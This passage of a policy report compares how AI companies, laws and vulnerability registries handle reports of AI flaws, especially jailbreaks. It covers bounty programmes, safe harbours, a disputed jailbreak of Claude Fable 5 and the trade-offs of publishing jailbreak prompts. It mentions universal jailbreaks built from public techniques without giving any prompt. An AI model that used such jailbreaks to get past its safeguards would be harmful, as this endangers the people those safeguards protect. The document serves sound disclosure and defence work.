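All three companies accept reports of conventional security flaws in their AI products, and Longpre and colleagues found that each has a channel for them that permits public disclosure. Their rules for jailbreaks differ much more:

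| Company | Route for jailbreaks | Who may use it | May the reporter publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Only with consent |
| Anthropic | Bounty programme for the same risks | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Only with consent, even after a fix |
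| Anthropic | Programme for cyberattack jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in the product | Any user | No agreed process |

Most of the table comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who campaign for more open reporting. Gleave also runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several of the companies it criticizes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* page supports their account of the company's agreement. Participants may disclose certain facts, including the programme's existence and their own part in it.

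Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate the problem, however, when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to report a jailbreak of this kind safely. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form for universal jailbreaks that produce information related to biological threats. The form predates their article by more than four months, but it doesn't cover chemical or nuclear weapons, and being able to submit a report doesn't give a researcher permission to publish it.

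Google rejects a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Even if Google is right about the time needed, that is a reason to set a longer deadline. Reporters would still need a proper way to describe a serious attack, and the "thumbs-down" button they have to use has no space for the method and sends no acknowledgement.

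Companies may also have a legal motive for keeping reports informal, because a written record that they knew about a danger could later help someone sue them for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this as one explanation for unanswered reports, though they have no direct evidence of it in any particular case.

### Legal protection for reporters

Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their disclosure rules. Someone who reports that a chatbot exposes other users' files is fairly well protected if the company's security policy includes one. Reporting a jailbreak is riskier because asking a model for harmful output usually breaks the company's terms of use, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a safe harbour may not apply when the policy excludes jailbreaks. The company could then close the researcher's account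 without going to court.

A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it, so a prosecutor, or another company whose model the researcher tested with the same prompt, could still take legal action. Some governments offer protection too. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, but its definition of that research covers security flaws, which may not include harmful answers from a model. French law, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, protects people who report a flaw in good faith only if they report it exclusively to the national cybersecurity agency, so a researcher who relies on that law gives up the option of publishing.

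Two proposals from 2025 were meant to close these gaps. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues called for standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for researchers, broad disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. They built part of that system the following year as FLARE-AI. In *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute proposed adapting vulnerability disclosure programmes to cover ways around a model's safeguards. They stressed that these programmes need a clear scope and can't replace sound security in the rest of the system.

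Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 adopts several of these ideas. It is open to anyone and lets researchers tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its differences from Anthropic's biological and chemical programme to political pressure after the US government reportedly cut off access to Fable 5. The timing fits, but secrecy may also be easier to justify for weapons that could kill thousands of people.

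### What is different about AI flaws

A jailbreak often affects several companies at once. Bieringer and colleagues note that known kinds of attack on AI generally don't depend on a particular model, whereas a bug in conventional software usually belongs to one piece of code. This makes it unclear which company's deadline should determine when a report is published. If one company fixes its chatbot in ten days and another needs ten weeks, publishing after the first fix would expose the second company's users.

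Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected organisation. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether someone who has signed one company's non-disclosure agreement may warn a competitor about the same jailbreak. A reporter who wants to warn every affected organisation should therefore read the agreement before submitting anything, and perhaps go to a coordinator first.

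If anyone can download a model, the developer can't change the copies people already have, even after releasing a safer version. Waiting until everyone has the fix would mean waiting forever, so a reporter has to set some other limit on how long to delay publication.

Readers may be able to use a published jailbreak prompt immediately. Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that each report usually covers only one part of a full attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably manage without the report. Neither argument applies to a jailbreak that works when a user pastes it into a chat window. The arguments do apply to some other AI flaws, such as a bug in a model server that an attacker can reach only after breaking into a company's network.

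Withholding a jailbreak prompt protects users for only a short time if others can easily find a jailbreak themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Even so, publishing a prompt would save unskilled attackers from having to search for one.

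Finally, reporters can't safely keep evidence that is illegal to possess, such as a sexual image of a child made by an image generator. Saving every reply or asking a second tester to repeat the result is then dangerous. Hashing the image doesn't help, because the reporter would have to keep the original to reveal it later. The safest course is to stop testing and contact the authorities or a child-protection organisation that can lawfully handle the material. Such a claim may stay unconfirmed in public even if the company and the police know it is true.

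### Which laws require a report?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the EU AI Act and China's 2021 vulnerability rules all require companies to report certain problems to the authorities. None requires an outside researcher to publish an unconfirmed flaw, and only the Chinese rules directly restrict when a researcher may publish one.

Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. Under Article 14, a manufacturer that learns of one must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, both to a national response team and to ENISA. "Actively exploited" means that there is reliable evidence of a malicious actor using the flaw, so an untested claim doesn't trigger the duty. A case like Ray would be harder to judge, because attacks on users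 were well documented while the supplier denied that its product had a vulnerability. Manufacturers must have a coordinated disclosure policy only from December 2027. The Act probably covers an AI model sold as part of a product more clearly than a chatbot used only through a website.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and major disruption of critical infrastructure. Bieringer and colleagues object that the Act defines reportable incidents by the harm they cause, not by whether they stem from a security flaw. Developers therefore don't have to report a jailbreak under Article 55 if nobody has used it to cause harm, even if they have confirmed it.

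Article 73 contains a similar duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It applies once it is reasonably likely that the system caused the harm, so a company can't wait for proof. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

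China has the most far-reaching rules, in force since 1 September 2021. A supplier must report a vulnerability in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. It must also verify the flaw, but the rules don't clearly require verification before reporting, so a cautious company might report unconfirmed claims. Researchers generally may not publish before the supplier has a remedy. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess this with the supplier and inform two ministries. They may not exaggerate the danger or give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the supplier. If the rules cover jailbreaks at all, a researcher in China who found one jailbreak in models from three countries could tell each developer, but might break the law by sending the details to CERT/CC.

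### Publishing early or waiting

Early publication helps most when users can protect themselves. Operators of Ray clusters, for example, could have taken their clusters off the open internet without waiting for a patch. Users of a hosted chatbot can often do little except stop entering private information. For many jailbreaks, users can do nothing, because the people at risk are the victims of whoever misuses the model. In those cases publication helps mainly by putting pressure on the company, which a description can do without including the prompt.

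Delaying publication also has drawbacks. CERT/CC argues that without a reliable route to publication, people who find flaws feel forced to go public to make suppliers act. It also warns that every agreement to wait is provisional, because an attacker who finds the same flaw isn't bound by it. Both points make an unlimited non-disclosure agreement hard to defend. Such an agreement keeps a flaw secret even after it is fixed, when attackers have much less to gain from the details and other developers could still learn from them.

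A false accusation can also do damage, and a company whose chatbot is accused of leaking a conversation usually has no public source code it can use to disprove the claim. Small developers are at greater risk because they may have nobody to answer the press or hundreds of worried users.

A contested claim can have large consequences, as the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows. Within days, a researcher publicly claimed to have broken the model's safety controls. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied that the demonstration bypassed its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The US government also shut down access to the model within days, because of what Barton-Cooper and Gleave call an "alleged" narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks. This may not be the jailbreak the researcher claimed.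 According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the government lifted its export controls on 30 June and users would regain access the next day.

The government's caution, which left customers without a product for weeks, is easier to justify if the jailbreak gave attackers real help than if it was minor. Outsiders can't tell which it was, because the public record includes a dispute and a decision but no independent test. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. According to Quartz (2026), it would score how much capability an attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could discover the jailbreak. These all measure severity, so a government would still need to know separately whether anyone had reproduced the result.

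How much to publish should therefore depend on the evidence and on how easily a stranger could use the details. Applied to some typical cases, that gives:

| Case | What the reporter could reasonably publish |
|---|---|
| A code flaw that a second tester has reproduced, with a silent supplier | Full details at the deadline, with advice on protection |
| Behaviour that the supplier admits but calls intended | A full description with the supplier's explanation, and advice on safe settings |
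| A working jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions | Its existence, its success rate and the dates of contact, but not the prompt |
| A single leak that nobody could repeat | One observation, with private data removed and no claim about how often it happens |
| A serious accusation with no test behind it | Nothing until someone has tested it |

If attackers are already using the flaw, the reporter should publish protective advice at once and can leave the technical details until later.

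The published report should state in its first lines that the flaw is unconfirmed, because databases and news sites tend to copy the opening and drop the rest. It should also give the date the reporter contacted the supplier and quote any reply. If a later test contradicts the claim, the reporter should correct the original page and leave it online, for the same reason OSVDB kept its false entries.

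## How do community-run and government-run registries compare?

Nobody has measured whether government-run or community-run registries make fewer mistakes. Government-run registries generally have steadier funding and clearer procedures for correcting an entry, while community-run ones accept more kinds of AI flaw but often depend on a few people. Speed varies so much within each group that neither is clearly faster. The groups also overlap. A public body in Luxembourg started GCVE, a numbering system in which companies and research groups assign their own identifiers. The US government pays for the CVE List, but companies write many of its records.

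### The registries side by side

| Registry | Who pays | Who decides | What it admits | Who can correct an entry | Past versions | Errors and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE List | US government | CNAs, supervised by Roots | Security weaknesses in publicly available products | The CNA that owns it, or a higher body after a dispute | Public on GitHub | Error rate unknown; a number takes anything from moments to months |
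| EU Vulnerability Database (EUVD) | European Union | ENISA | Vulnerabilities, mostly from other sources | ENISA, or the original publisher for copied data | Unclear | Error rate unknown |
| Japan Vulnerability Notes (JVN) | Japanese government | Two organisations, IPA and JPCERT/CC | Software vulnerabilities | The same two organisations | Dated list of changes | Error rate unknown |
| CNNVD (China) | Chinese government | An office of the Ministry of State Security | Software vulnerabilities | The operator | Not public | 13 days late on average in 2017; 267 altered dates |
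| CNVD (China) | Chinese government | The national response team | Software vulnerabilities | The operator | Unclear | Error rate unknown |
| AVID | A non-profit; amount unclear | AVID's team | Failures of general-purpose AI | AVID's team; outsiders can propose changes | Partly, on GitHub | Error rate unknown; some faulty imports |
| AI Incident Database | A non-profit and its supporters; amount unclear | Human editors | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | The editors | Downloadable snapshots | Error rate unknown |
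| GCVE | European Union and CIRCL | Each numbering authority | Whatever the authority considers relevant | The authority that published it | Depends on the authority | Error rate unknown |

### Who pays for the CVE Program?

CISA is the CVE Program's only sponsor and pays MITRE to run it. The contract that nearly lapsed in April 2025 was worth $57.8 million, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. CISA used an option to extend the contract until 16 March 2026, but didn't answer questions about what would happen after that.

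CISA blamed contract administration for the scare, but MITRE's vice president Yosry Barsoum said CISA had "identified incremental funding" to keep the work going. These accounts could both be true if CISA had the money in its budget but hadn't yet committed it to the contract. The scare came after the Trump administration cancelled more than $28 million of MITRE's other contracts, which helps explain the alarm.

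The Program's finances looked safer by early 2026. In January the CVE Board heard that there was "no funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well beyond that month. In March, CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. According to unnamed sources, the Program now had a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a Board member, said it had previously competed with other projects for leftover money.

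The public knows that the CVE Program has funding, but can't check how much or how long it will last, because the contract is secret. A member of the CVE Board has asked to see the contract at several meetings, and MITRE has refused, citing legal protections. A freedom of information request also went unanswered, according to CSO Online.

Congress may write CISA's role in the CVE Program into law. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported in June that a lawmaker had proposed doing this through the 2027 defence bill. Such a law would make it harder for CISA to drop the Program, but it would also entrench American control. In January, members of the CVE Board had discussed a draft from a congressional committee. They said that, to their knowledge, nobody had consulted the Program, and some worried that detailed legislation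 would take away its flexibility.

CISA has promised funding, but the agency itself has lost staff and budget, and by March 2026 it had gone more than a year without a Senate-confirmed director. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who ran its vulnerability response work and had publicly assured the industry in April that funding was secure, planned to start another job in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

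### Who controls the CVE Program?

The CVE Board formally approves the Program's rules, but CSO Online describes the 24-member Board as largely advisory and says MITRE makes the final decisions on operations. The secrecy of the contract supports that description, since a board that controlled the Program could presumably read the agreement that pays for it.

Control of the CVE Program has become somewhat less American. In April 2026 only 83 of the 502 CNAs were European, and the program's Board had no European representative, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* (2026). On 3 December ENISA announced that it had become a Top-Level Root, a position that only CISA and MITRE had held before. Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program* reports that ENISA will recruit and supervise CNAs in its own branch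 and handle disputes there.

If a French company that makes an AI agent refuses to assign a number to a flaw that a researcher has reported, the dispute could now go to ENISA instead of MITRE, provided the company's CNA belongs to ENISA's branch. Existing European CNAs don't have to move, so the effect will depend on how many choose to. By August, 20 organisations were under ENISA, eight of which had moved from MITRE (Bada, 2026, *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois*). The newest included NATO's communications agency and a company specialising in AI.

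But the CVE Program still depends on US money despite ENISA's promotion. If CISA stopped paying, ENISA could still supervise its CNAs, but somebody would have to take over MITRE's central services. Allor and others created the CVE Foundation in 2025 to prepare for that. Since the new contract, Allor has preferred to influence the existing Program rather than replace it.

### The EU and Japanese databases

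The European Union also has its own database, the EUVD, which ENISA opened in 2025 under NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law. The EUVD gives each flaw an EU identifier, lists any corresponding CVE number, and combines information from several sources. In Help Net Security's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is now an EU obligation* (2026), ENISA's Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho says the agency wants to strengthen the shared system, not fragment it, and to keep its services compatible with CVE.

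This makes the EUVD useful if another database goes offline, but a weak independent check, because when it copies a CVE record it also copies any mistakes in it. The EUVD could become more important, as some Europeans have reportedly discussed changing the Cyber Resilience Act to refer to ENISA's identifiers instead of CVE numbers.

Japan's arrangement is older and involves more checking. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government agency, receives reports from people in Japan. JPCERT/CC, the country's main coordinator, contacts the suppliers. The two then publish an entry in JVN with the supplier's response and a dated list of later changes. JPCERT/CC is also a Root in the CVE Program, so JVN works alongside the CVE List, and many JVN entries have CVE numbers.

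When a supplier can't be reached, a committee decides whether JVN publishes the flaw, and one of its conditions is that someone has verified that the flaw exists. An unanswered report about an abandoned chatbot program would therefore need more evidence than a CVE number requires. The condition doesn't apply to everything IPA publishes. Its larger database, JVN iPedia, also imports entries from the NVD, and these are only as reliable as the originals.

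### China's databases and the altered dates

China has two well-known national vulnerability databases. The national response team, CNCERT/CC, runs CNVD. An office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, runs CNNVD. This gives CNNVD a conflict of interest, because an intelligence service may want to use a flaw before the public learns about it.

In 2017 the American security company Recorded Future compared how long CNNVD and the NVD took to list flaws after they first appeared online. CNNVD took 13 days on average, and the NVD 33. But CNNVD was much slower with some dangerous flaws, including ones that attackers were using. Recorded Future concluded that the ministry was probably holding these back to see whether its own hackers could use them.

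When Recorded Future looked again in 2018, CNNVD had changed the publication dates of 267 of the 268 entries it had identified as unusually delayed, so that the delays no longer showed. The company could prove this only because it had kept the earlier data. The changed dates make an innocent explanation harder to believe, though they don't prove why the entries were late, since a complicated flaw might take longer to write up. They also show why it matters whether a registry keeps its old versions public. The same change to the CVE List would leave a trace in its GitHub repository.

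These findings are eight years old, so they don't measure CNNVD's current delays. Later evidence is mostly about who sees a vulnerability report, not when it becomes public. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how information that companies must give the industry ministry can reach CNCERT/CC and then its partners, which include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security. A supplier that obeys China's 2021 reporting rules may therefore be telling an intelligence service about an unfixed flaw.

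The industry ministry has its own platform for these mandatory reports, separate from CNNVD and CNVD. The platform is divided into specialised databases, one of which appears to be for AI products. If so, China has an official registry specifically for AI flaws, which the CVE Program lacks. It is unclear whether the database covers only software weaknesses or also jailbreaks and harmful output.

### How GCVE assigns numbers

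The Computer Incident Response Center Luxembourg (CIRCL) launched GCVE in April 2025, during the CVE contract scare. In *GCVE*, CIRCL's Dulaunoy (2026), in *GCVE*, describes a system in which numbering authorities assign identifiers and publish records without asking a central body. It works like this:

1. An organisation applies to become a GCVE Numbering Authority (GNA). One way to qualify is to have a public disclosure policy and a public page where it lists new vulnerabilities.
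2. GCVE gives it a number of its own and adds it to a public directory. A cryptographic signature lets users check that nobody has tampered with the directory.
3. The GNA creates identifiers that begin with its own number. Two GNAs can't produce the same identifier by accident, so they don't need to consult each other.
4. The GNA publishes its records, and other databases can collect them.

According to GCVE (2026), identifiers usually consist of "GCVE", the GNA's number, the year and a unique number. GNA number 0 stands for the CVE Program, so CVE-2023-40224 becomes GCVE-0-2023-40224. GNAs may also keep a format they already use. For example, VulDB's entry VDB-305076 becomes GCVE-100-305076, according to its *Global CVE Allocation System*.

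GCVE has some central control, since someone has to maintain the directory and decide which organisations qualify, but that decision is made once for each organisation rather than for each flaw. CIRCL also runs the main public database, db.gcve.eu, which combined more than 25 sources when it opened in January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Welcome Global Cybersecurity Vulnerability Enumeration Launch*. If CIRCL lost its funding, this would therefore cause problems, but the GNAs could continue to publish and someone else could collect their records.

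Each GNA decides for itself what counts as a vulnerability (GCVE, 2025). A record may also cover related information that wouldn't fit a traditional vulnerability entry. An AI safety organisation that became a GNA could therefore probably assign identifiers to jailbreaks or cases of bias, which the CVE Program mostly excludes, without waiting for others to agree on a definition.

GNAs can also choose to share records only within a closed group. Two AI companies could use the number of a private record to discuss a dangerous jailbreak without publishing the prompt. The CVE Program's disclosure rule doesn't allow this. But an outsider who comes across a private number may have no record to read.

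### Duplicates and disputes in GCVE

GCVE allows several identifiers for the same flaw, including when a supplier disagrees with another GNA. For example, if Anyscale and Bishop Fox had both been GNAs, neither could have blocked the other from publishing a record about Ray. Bishop Fox could have called the missing identity check a vulnerability in its record, while Anyscale could have explained in its own that operators should keep Ray off the open internet.

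The CVE Program aims for one record per flaw, so it has to settle who controls that record. In October 2025, according to the CVE Board's minutes, some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision on disputed records. Others preferred to keep both sides' views in the record and let users decide. The Board asked a working group to list all open disputes for review. GCVE lets each side keep its own record, so it doesn't have to settle who controls a shared one.

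This protects reporters from a supplier's veto, but it makes more work for readers. Someone who sees only Bishop Fox's record would miss Anyscale's advice, and a scanner that failed to connect the two might count them as separate flaws. DCOD's *Gestion des vulnérabilités* (2026) warns that more catalogues could fragment the data and create duplicates. Software can link records that cite the same product or CVE number, but two descriptions of a chatbot's behaviour may have too little in common to match automatically.

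False records could be harder to remove from GCVE than from the CVE List. MITRE rejected the invented SQLite records all at once, and every member of the CVE Program should have followed. GCVE has no central approval authority, so if a GNA kept a fabricated record, nobody could reject it for the whole system. Users would have to ignore that GNA, which is easy because its number appears in every identifier it assigns.

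GCVE plans to publish measurements of GNAs' transparency and stability. These don't assess a GNA's approach to disclosure, and a GNA that publishes full attack details immediately can still meet the standard. The measurements also don't seem to cover whether the reported flaws are real, so a GNA that reliably published well-formatted reports of made-up flaws could score well until someone tested them.

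### Money and continuity at AVID and the AI Incident Database

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, the non-profit behind AVID, operates on a much smaller scale than the CVE Program. Majumdar's announcement of the 2026 rebuild gives no figures for its budget or staff. AVID's output has been uneven, which fits a project that relies on a few people's time. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted the entries on its website:

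| Year in AVID number | Vulnerabilities | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 13 | 5 |
| 2023 | 27 | 3 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2 |

The count is incomplete, because it includes only 10 reports from before 2026, while AVID's own list showed 33. Even so, the gap in 2024 suggests the project had largely stopped adding entries. It then added several hundred in early 2026, mostly from automated scans and CVE records. Majumdar promised a new release every one or two weeks. Automation makes that pace more realistic, but people still have to maintain the import tools and notice when they go wrong.

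The AI Incident Database has grown more steadily. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues report that it held over 750 incidents, supported by more than 3,000 reports. By March 2026 it had 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, according to figures that Krawczyk and colleagues cite. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, maintains the database, and editors select and write the entries. Three of the five people who wrote *Lessons for Editors* worked at UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation. This suggests the database has institutional support, though UL Research Institutes may not be paying for the editing.

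Human editing limits how much detail the database can add. When Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper, 214 incidents had labels from a scheme for classifying harm and 188 had labels from another for classifying technical causes, fewer than three in ten incidents in each case. The low coverage may not be a backlog, because the harm scheme's creators meant it partly as a demonstration. But anyone using those labels to count how often AI systems cause financial loss, for example, would miss most of the incidents.

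Both projects let people download their data, so another organisation could preserve the entries if either closed. It would be harder to replace the editors and their knowledge of old decisions. A community database can close even when it is respected and many companies find it useful, as OSVDB did in 2016. Its leaders blamed a lack of support from the industry. Government money can also become uncertain with little warning, as it did in the CVE scare, but in that case companies and governments around the world noticed the danger within a day.

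### Are official registries more reliable?

Official registries can pay staff, write binding rules and require suppliers to cooperate, which should make them more reliable. The CVE Program also has a formal dispute process and a public history of changes, and JVN requires verification in at least one kind of case.

But these are only reasons to expect fewer errors, not measurements of error rates. In the SQLite case, invented flaws reached several official databases within days, and in the CNNVD case, an official operator changed dates in a misleading way. Some CVE records are also incomplete. Tom Alrich, who works on product identifiers, said in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) that a large and growing share of new records don't identify the affected product in a form that software can read. A company's scanner could miss such a flaw even if the record is otherwise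 correct.

CISA may already have some of the evidence needed. Its September 2026 paper suggests ways to measure the Program's quality, such as counting the conflicts of interest the Program finds and resolves. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told Starks that many of the proposed measurements could be made today but that nobody shares the results. Publishing the results would help people judge how complete the records are, even if not how accurate they are.

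Community registries make mistakes too, and some of AVID's entries have missing or duplicated descriptions. Outsiders exposed the fake SQLite flaws, which is a good argument for community checking. But it doesn't show that community databases contain fewer errors, because the people who tested those flaws were correcting the CVE List, not maintaining a rival database.

The AI Incident Database's editors record alleged harm without deciding who is right, so an entry can be accurate even if the allegation later turns out to be false. A CVE record that described a nonexistent flaw, however, would be wrong by the CVE Program's own standards. Simply comparing false claims in the two registries would therefore understate the AI Incident Database's reliability.

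### Are community registries faster and broader?

Community registries are broader than government-run ones mainly in the types of flaw they accept. AVID and the AI Incident Database include biased and harmful output, which the CVE List generally doesn't. A CVE working group's draft guidance on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers deals mainly with unsafe loading of model files and prompt injection. The group also told the CVE Board that most problems arise in applications that use AI models, not in the models themselves.

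Community-run registries are much smaller than government-run ones. The CVE Program published more than 67,000 records in less than nine months of 2026, about 49 times the total number of incidents the AI Incident Database had collected by March. Most of those CVE records have nothing to do with AI, so the figures don't show which registry covers AI better. Some official registries also have a broad scope. The OECD's monitor, for example, accepts many kinds of hazards and incidents.

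There is little evidence that community registries are faster. AVID probably listed the GPT Academic flaw about a year after the CVE Program did, but that is only one imported record, and AVID may list new jailbreaks much sooner. The AI Incident Database's editors often depend on news reports, which can appear long after the event.

Eylam Milner, whose company Echo is a CNA, told IT Pro that some flaws get CVE numbers almost immediately while others take weeks or months, depending on who handles them. GCVE removes one source of delay because a GNA never has to wait for another organisation's approval. But a CNA that numbers flaws in its own products also waits little, so GCVE should make the most difference to researchers who would otherwise have to wait for another organisation to process their reports.

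Publishing unconfirmed reports quickly can be a disadvantage. A slower process might have given someone time to spot the errors in the SQLite advisories before they got CVE numbers. A registry can publish quickly and still protect readers if it marks the claim as unconfirmed and updates the entry when somebody tests it.

### An audit that would measure error rates

An audit could compare the error rates of two registries by testing random samples of their entries. It would have to compare similar flaws, since a bug in a model server is much easier to check than a chatbot's answer. One way to do it would be:

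1. Choose a type of flaw that both registries accept, such as code flaws in AI products reported in the same year.
2. Remove entries that one registry copied from the other, then draw a random sample from each.
3. Have two people test each flaw separately on the named version, without telling them which registry listed it.
4. Classify each entry as correct, real but wrong in an important detail, false, or impossible to test.
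5. Check separately whether the entry accurately describes its source.
6. Record how long the registry took to list the flaw after it became public, and how long it took to correct any error that someone pointed out.

Auditors should report the average delay for the slowest tenth of entries as well as for all entries. CNNVD's average of 13 days looked good in 2017 because long delays affected only a small share of its entries.

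If one registry's true error rate were 5% and the other's 10%, auditors would need to sample about 430 testable entries from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Testing all 860 entries once, at four hours each, would take 3,440 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person. Using a second tester, as in step 3, would double the hours of work.

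AVID has too few suitable entries for a comparison with the CVE List. In March 2026 it listed only 15 reports that described code or command execution in programming tools and had no CVE number in the title. Even if testers confirmed all 15, AVID's true error rate for such reports could plausibly be as high as 18%. Auditors could instead rerun a sample of AVID's 511 automated scans to check whether the results are repeatable, but that wouldn't show how AVID compares with the CVE List.

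Reports about hosted chatbots would need a different audit schedule. Suppliers replace these models so often that auditors could no longer test many of last year's entries. Auditors would have to select reports as they arrived and test them within days, before anyone knew which ones the supplier would confirm.
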